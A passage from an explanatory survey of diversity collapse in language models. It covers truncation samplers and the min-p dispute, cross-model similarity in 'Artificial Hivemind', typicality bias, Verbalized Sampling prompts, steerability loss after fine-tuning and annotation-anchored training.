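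This keeps noise out at high temperatures but also limits how much variety a higher temperature can restore. Tang and colleagues recommend setting n to about 1 and give 1.9 as a typical σ. With those values, a token is kept only if its original probability is at least 15% of the top token's. In the five-token example, the second token's probability is only 2% of the top token's, so top-n-sigma would always pick the top token at that step, whatever the temperature. Raising n to 3 would keep all five tokens but also let in more noise elsewhere.

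Later rules change how the cut-off is found. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts where the sorted logits drop sharply, and this cut-off is also independent of temperature. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) varies the strictness of a rule like top-n-sigma according to the model's uncertainty at each token.

### When truncation helps accuracy

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found that the benefit of truncation depends on the model. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the other seven lost at most 10. No truncation rule improved the accuracy of the more robust models at temperatures of 0.7 or 1, but every rule improved the accuracy of the fragile models at 1.3. Truncation also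 delayed or prevented the fragile models' breakdown at temperatures up to 2.

Using a truncation rule seems to matter more than which rule is used. Troshin and colleagues compared top-k, nucleus sampling, min-p and two other rules on mathematics problems. When they plotted accuracy against variety of wording, the rules mostly followed the same curve, and none clearly outperformed the others. Accuracy still fell as the temperature rose, even with the best rule.

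### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K as percentages of correct answers. Greedy decoding scored 84.9%.

| Sampling | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 81.5 | 75.2 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
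| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 83.3 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 32.2 | 0.1 |

Min-p and nucleus sampling perform about equally well at temperatures up to 1. Above that, the model keeps more of its accuracy with min-p, but still loses much of it. The paper also reports results for min-p at 0.1, but the 3B and 8B models have identical results at temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3, which looks like a copying error.

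The most relevant result for diversity comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tried 20 settings of each rule with Mistral 7B on GSM8K and measured how widely the embeddings of correct solutions were spread. Min-p gave a better balance between accuracy and spread than nucleus sampling. This conflicts with Troshin and colleagues' finding, though they used a different model and measured diversity in wording.

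Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the min-p paper's evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it doesn't support the claims. They mainly criticized a study in which 54 regular chatbot users rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity. The original paper compared min-p only with nucleus sampling and left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, which were a third of those collected.

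Nguyen and colleagues had also pooled all the settings into a single test, including one with the nucleus threshold at 0.1. At that threshold, the most likely token is the only one that can be sampled whenever its probability is at least 10%, so sampling is nearly greedy. At a temperature of 1, stories written with this setting scored 2.4 out of 10 for diversity, compared with 5.8 for min-p. With a more usual threshold of 0.9, nucleus sampling scored 7.0 and min-p scored 7.7, the same as sampling without truncation.

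Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the settings intended to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one result remained significant, and it was for quality, not diversity, at a temperature of 3.

The study's limits weaken the evidence for both sides. Everyone rated the same three stories for each setting, so even complete agreement among the raters would be little evidence about the sampler's other stories. The scores at a temperature of 3 are also suspicious, because stories sampled without truncation averaged 6.8 out of 10 for quality, yet the same temperature reduced the GSM8K accuracy of a similar model, Llama 3.1 70B, to 0.1%. The software may have been removing unlikely tokens by default.

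Schaeffer and colleagues also tested models from four families on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with six cut-offs for each truncation rule. When they compared samplers using the same number of settings for each, min-p's best score was about the same as the others'. When they reran the test with a different prompt format, min-p came out ahead for two of 12 models. This comparison is weaker evidence about high temperatures, because the best GSM8K scores usually come from low temperatures, where truncation makes little difference.

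In a third set of experiments, a language model judged creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as nucleus sampling. Min-p's best result was a 56.5% win rate against ordinary sampling, at a temperature of 1.5. The same settings with another random seed gave 52.9%, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing ratings and running a second human study that applied temperature before truncation and used whole stories instead of short extracts. They say the second study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the new data differently. Min-p beat the other samplers in some high-temperature settings, but its own scores for both quality and diversity were higher at lower temperatures.

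Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may help at high temperatures, and Nguyen and colleagues' own benchmarks show little difference at low ones. It is still unclear whether a high temperature with min-p gives more varied answers of the same quality than a temperature of 1 does. The second human study suggests that it doesn't, at least for stories.

### Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested sampling on a much wider range of requests. They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for their main experiments. They ran more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each query. For each set of 50, they computed the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.

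With nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. With min-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 2, the share above 0.8 was 61%. The paper describes the second figure as a share of answer pairs, but its chart shows averages for each query. If both figures are shares of averages, the second settings reduced similarity noticeably, though most sets of answers stayed similar.

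At these settings, min-p keeps only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's original probability, so a strongly collapsed model may still have only one token to choose from at many steps.

Answers from different models were also similar, with an average similarity between two models of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of gpt-4o, from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. For each query, the 25 models produced 1,250 answers, from which Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. If each model wrote in its own distinct way, all 50 would come from one model.

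*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* points out that random mixing would give about 22 models, so eight is closer to what separate models would produce than to what interchangeable ones would. It also finds that answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The 61% found under min-p is still two to three times that share, so some real convergence remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell whether models are more alike than people, who might also often choose a metaphor as old as "time is a river".

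The version of *Artificial Hivemind* that its critics quote concluded that solutions were needed in training. The critics reply that the failure of one sampling rule, whose benefit for diversity is in doubt, is little evidence about whether other changes made after training would work. The paper's current version treats both sampling and training as parts of the solution.

### Why sampling can't separate similar models

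A sampling rule for one model uses only that model's probabilities, which contain no information about what other models will answer. Suppose two models each compare time to a river 90% of the time and to a thief 10% of the time. The chance that their answers match is

Σ p_i q_i = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

where p and q are the two models' probabilities. This is also the chance that two answers from the same model match. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 2 changes the split to 75–25 in both models and lowers the chance to 0.63. Even an infinite temperature would lower it only to 0.5, because both models would still be choosing between the same two metaphors. Truncation would raise it again if it removed the thief. Neither operation changes which option a model ranks first, so two models with the same favourite keep it at every setting.

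Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data, or data generated by other models, may explain the similarity they found, but they didn't test this. If models do share the same preferences, asking several of them gives no more variety than asking one repeatedly. With a 90–10 split, three answers would all be rivers 73% of the time, whether they came from three such models or from one.

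## Whether prompting can bring back the lost variety

A sampling rule works with the probabilities a model assigns to its answers after one prompt. Another prompt produces different probabilities from the same weights, so an answer that almost never follows a plain request may be common after a different prompt.

Suppose a model asked for a metaphor for time compares it to a river in 99.99% of its answers and almost never to a thief. If training only made the thief metaphor unlikely in response to a plain request, asking for "a metaphor that isn't a river" may bring it out. If training erased the metaphor from the weights, no prompt or sampler can recover it unless the user supplies it, and the developer has to retrain the model. A prompt that works proves the model still had the metaphor, but a failed prompt doesn't prove it was erased, because a different prompt might work.

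### Typicality bias in preference data

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that models collapse partly because human raters prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have met them before or can process them easily. The paper calls this typicality bias and adds it to the reward:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

R_true is the answer's real quality, and the base model's probability for the text stands in for how typical it is. With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

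π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp( R_true(y) / beta ), where γ = 1 + α / beta

In GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, equally good answers keep their reference odds, but typicality bias raises those odds to the power γ. If α and β are both 0.1, γ is 2, and reference odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, and Skobelev and colleagues note that effects of this kind persist as preference data grows.

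Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Using 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, which means raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case some of α reflects a sensible preference.

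The size of the effect is also uncertain because the estimate of α uses the log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent among answers of L tokens is 1 + α / (beta × L). With α at 0.57 and beta at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for one-token answers and 1.06 for 100-token answers.

The bias also can't explain losses before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with a published checkpoint from each training stage. Embedding distance fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before preference training.

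### Asking for answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling is a prompt meant to restore variety. The user asks the model for five responses, each with a numeric probability, and tells it to sample them at random from either the full distribution or its tails, where every probability should be below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt asks for a joke about coffee, that response is one particular joke. If it asks for five jokes, the response is a list, and if it asks for jokes with probabilities, the model should produce something close to the distribution of jokes in the pretraining text.

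In one test, models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. But when asked for a distribution over the 50 states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the frequencies of the state names in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Jang and colleagues likewise found that models can describe distributions they can't sample from. An application could ask the model for probabilities and do the sampling itself.

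The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each prompt in batches of five. Embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with plain requests. Human raters also scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Plain request | Request for a list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
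| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounted for 93% of the improvement and the probabilities added almost nothing, but for stories the list alone had almost no effect.

A large gain in the average distance between answers could come from a few repeated answers or from many different ones. Suppose a model returns the same five jokes in all six batches. Of the 435 pairs among the 30 answers, 360 still compare two different jokes. If all different jokes are equally far apart, the score is 83% of what 30 different jokes would get.

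On Tulu 3, Verbalized Sampling kept the embedding distance of poems near 30% at every post-training stage. The paper describes this as retaining 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Plain requests retained 23.8% after DPO, so the prompt recovered a little over half of the diversity lost with plain requests.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At comparable quality, Verbalized Sampling gave more variety than plain requests or lists, and users could combine it with a higher temperature. The highest temperature they tested was well below the 2.6 at which Fithian and colleagues got their best coverage of programming problems.

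The extra variety proved useful in training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions, and three small models were trained on them. Their average accuracy on three tests was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% after training on questions from plain requests, 34.3% on those from lists and 36.1% on those from Verbalized Sampling.

### Probabilities or just a longer list?

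*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a simpler prompt for as many answers as possible. The table shows the percentage of valid answers each model covered on simple questions with many correct answers, when it could list up to 100.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List, in the user's message | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| List with probabilities, in the user's message | 93.8 | 87.2 |
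| List, in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

The last row shows the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, which did worse than the simple list in the user's message with both models. Moving the instruction made more difference than adding probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had found that Verbalized Sampling covered more answers than lists did, but they asked for 20 answers at a time in separate calls. In one long list, all the earlier answers are in the model's context, so the probabilities may add little. These are short factual answers, though, and the human ratings suggest that probabilities matter more for stories.

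Springer and colleagues tested prompting on stories from open models, where they could compare the results with base models of the same size. They asked the post-trained models to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write 2, 8 or 32 different stories in one context. Both methods generally produced more varied stories than plain requests did, especially writing several stories in one context, but neither matched the base models' variety. They measured variety as the entropy of the story labels across all the pooled answers, which penalises repeated lists. Five jokes repeated six times would count as five effective answers, while 30 different jokes would count as 30.

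The two papers' seemingly conflicting findings about model size can both be true, since a larger model that has lost more variety has more to regain. Zhang and colleagues found that their prompts increased variety 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Springer and colleagues found that base models became more varied with size while their post-trained versions became less varied, under nearly every prompt.

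Prompts also include text that users never see, such as the chat template's markers separating the user's turn from the model's. Zhang and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for the claim that rigid templates restrict a model's creativity, and Springer and colleagues cite it for a similar effect of learned formatting and style. This is consistent with Fortier and colleagues' finding that a base model's metaphors converged on rivers after a friendly opening phrase. If the template is part of the cause, anyone running an open model can recover some variety by leaving it out, though the model may follow instructions less well. Not every change of format helps. For example, suppressing the reasoning of Olmo's Think models restored no diversity on most tasks.

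### Several answers folded into one

Some of the variety lost across answers may now appear within a single answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that diversity drops largely because post-training removes unhelpful text and combines information that the base model spreads over several answers.

One example prompt asks what medicine to take for a cold. Some of the base model's answers recommend paracetamol, while others suggest a hot bath and fluids, warn against antibiotics, or contain a fragment of code. The post-trained model gives one long answer that covers pain relievers, fluids, rest and the warning about antibiotics. An embedding model would score sixteen such answers as nearly identical, but any one of them would give a reader most of the useful content.

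Lake and colleagues checked whether information in the base model's answers also appeared in the post-trained model's. The missing information tended to be unhelpful. On questions with conflicting evidence, the base model's answers took different sides, while the post-trained model's answers more often covered both sides.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) names these two patterns. A model has distributional pluralism if its answers represent views in the same proportions as a population, and Overton pluralism if each answer covers the range of reasonable views. According to Lake and colleagues, post-training replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism.

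Post-training may move some variety from across separate answers into each answer, but single answers still leave out many views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* scored eight models using judgements from 1,208 people in the United States on 60 questions. The models averaged 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 means full coverage of the range of views. The main comparison includes no base models, so post-training may still have improved coverage. The idea also fits advice better than fiction, because one answer can list six cold remedies, but a single story can't provide the variety of six separate stories.

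In their second experiment, Lake and colleagues prompted base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to imitate post-trained models. When the prompts included example answers and hints about the content, the base models' answers were as similar to a post-trained model's as that model's own answers were to each other. Post-training therefore seems to select behaviour that the base model already has, although some of the similarity came from the hints. The result does not show that a post-trained model can still produce the base model's answers.

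### When instructions stop working

The strongest evidence that prompting can fail comes from Dierking and colleagues, who trained models on one side of everyday dilemmas. They then stated each side in turn as a principle and told the trained model to answer by it. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

Three epochs of SFT reduced the share of held-out questions on which Llama 3.1 was steerable from 88% to 0.9%. Its ability to recognise which option matched each side fell from 76% to 11%. In RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the trained side more dominant and reduced steerability further. The model chose the trained side by default on 57% of questions when the penalty's weight, beta, was 0.1, and on 92% when it was 0.001.

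The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. Another language model rated those answers on a seven-point scale, where 7 is full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. When told to argue against its training, the model scored 6.3 before training and 5.1 after. At a checkpoint where it almost never picked the opposing option from a list, its free answers still leaned towards that side when it was told to argue for it. All the training had used multiple-choice questions, so the loss was worst in the format the model had trained on.

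A few further SFT updates on recognising the two sides raised both recognition and steerability above 90% on held-out questions. This training included no steering prompts, although its wording was similar to theirs. The quick recovery suggests that the opposing views were still in the weights but that prompting no longer elicited them. However, each setting had only one training run.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default directly. The developer sets a target share for each perspective, and training adds a second KL penalty for missing it. The resulting shares are

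share ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (target share)^a

where a runs from 0 to 1 as the second penalty gets stronger. If ordinary RLHF favours one side by 99 to 1 and the target is an even split, an a of 0.5 gives odds of about 10 to 1. The proportions of answers within each perspective don't change. In practice their code pools answers over many prompts, so, as with constrained reward weights, a model could meet the target and still give each prompt a fixed answer. They have tested it only in two preliminary settings.

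### Keeping variety reachable with annotations

Springer and colleagues change the training so that the model can always recover its earlier variety. In their view, SFT teaches both how to write a good answer and which topics, places and characters to write about. SFT data is usually much narrower than pretraining text, so the model learns that narrow range along with the skill.

They tested this directly with about 200,000 short stories per training set, varying only how many topics the stories covered. Models trained on 5 topics wrote less varied stories than models trained on 14 or 48. In other tests, adding SFT examples lowered diversity, as did any change that made the model fit the SFT data more closely. Skobelev and colleagues' bound also predicts this when the examples are repetitive.

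Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, puts the choice of content into words:

1. Before pretraining, a language model writes short tags for each passage, such as "location:Paris" or "topic:family". The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
2. During SFT, each example contains the prompt, the tags for its answer, and the answer. The loss covers only the answer, apart from a small correction to keep the tag format stable, so SFT barely trains the model's choice of tags.
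3. When a user sends a prompt, the model samples tags first and then writes an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

The table shows the average entropy of the story labels for three model sizes.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored, without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

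The method closed 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model at 2.5 billion parameters, the best result of the three sizes, and 56% at 1 billion. The scores appear to be in bits, so the largest anchored model, which scored 1.42 higher than ordinary SFT, had about 2.7 times as many effective labels.

The last two rows use the same weights. When the 2.5B model skips the tags and answers directly, it is about as repetitive as a model with ordinary SFT. The weights can produce varied answers, but only when the model chooses its subject before it starts writing.

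The method barely lowered average accuracy on standard tests, from 62.4% without annotations to 62.3% with them for the 2.5B models. However, the anchored model did worse on seven of the nine tests and made up the difference mainly on one, BoolQ. A small loss would make sense because tags replaced ordinary text in pretraining.

The full method requires annotated pretraining text, so it can't be applied to an existing model. At 1 billion parameters, adding tags only during SFT gave an entropy of 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method. Annotating the pretraining text took about three days on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model, though the annotations can be reused for many models. The experiments stopped at SFT and did not test whether the variety would survive DPO or RLHF.

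### Variety on request and variety by default

The next table compares the variety of models' default outputs with the variety they produce when prompted differently or when they write tags first. The final column shows the level of variety before the collapse.

| Task and model | Measure | By default | With prompting or tags | Before the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Tulu 3 after DPO | Embedding distance | 10.8% | About 30% | 45.4% |
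| Stories, 2.5B annotation-anchored model | Label entropy | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Arguing the untrained side, Llama 3.1 | Agreement with that side, 1–7 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Choosing the requested side from two options, Llama 3.1 | Questions where both instructions work | – | 0.9% | 88% |

In the first three rows, much of the variety is still reachable, so training can't have erased all of it. In the last row, a prompt fails even though the model could still express the missing view in another format. Most diversity collapse probably doesn't erase the variety, but someone who can only write prompts can't get an answer that needs further training to bring it out.

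Getting varied answers on request also doesn't make the default answers varied. A teacher can ask for thirty story ideas in one message, but if thirty pupils each ask for one story, they all get the model's most likely story, and none of them has a reason to ask for a list. An application could solve this by requesting five stories behind the scenes and showing each pupil one at random. If the model returns the same five every time, however, the class will see only five stories. Fithian and colleagues' DRY-SFT trains the model on answers from such lists, so that a plain request also produces varied answers.

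Asking for several answers at once wastes tokens if the user reads only one. Five stories in one response take about as many output tokens as five stories requested separately. Asking for more batches in the same conversation also adds input tokens, because the model processes its earlier answers again each time unless the software caches them. Without caching, collecting 30 answers in six batches of five means reprocessing 75 answers in total, counting repeats. Brainstorming five one-line ideas and developing only one uses far fewer tokens, but in Springer and colleagues' tests it still left a large gap in variety compared with the base model.

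Prompting for variety can also lower quality. Zhang and colleagues found that lists and the basic form of Verbalized Sampling made creative writing worse, more so in smaller models, and that long lists made answers worse. Having the model reason first, or asking for the answers over several turns, avoided the drop in larger models and sometimes improved quality. On questions with many correct answers, precision stayed near 100%, so the extra variety didn't come from wrong answers.
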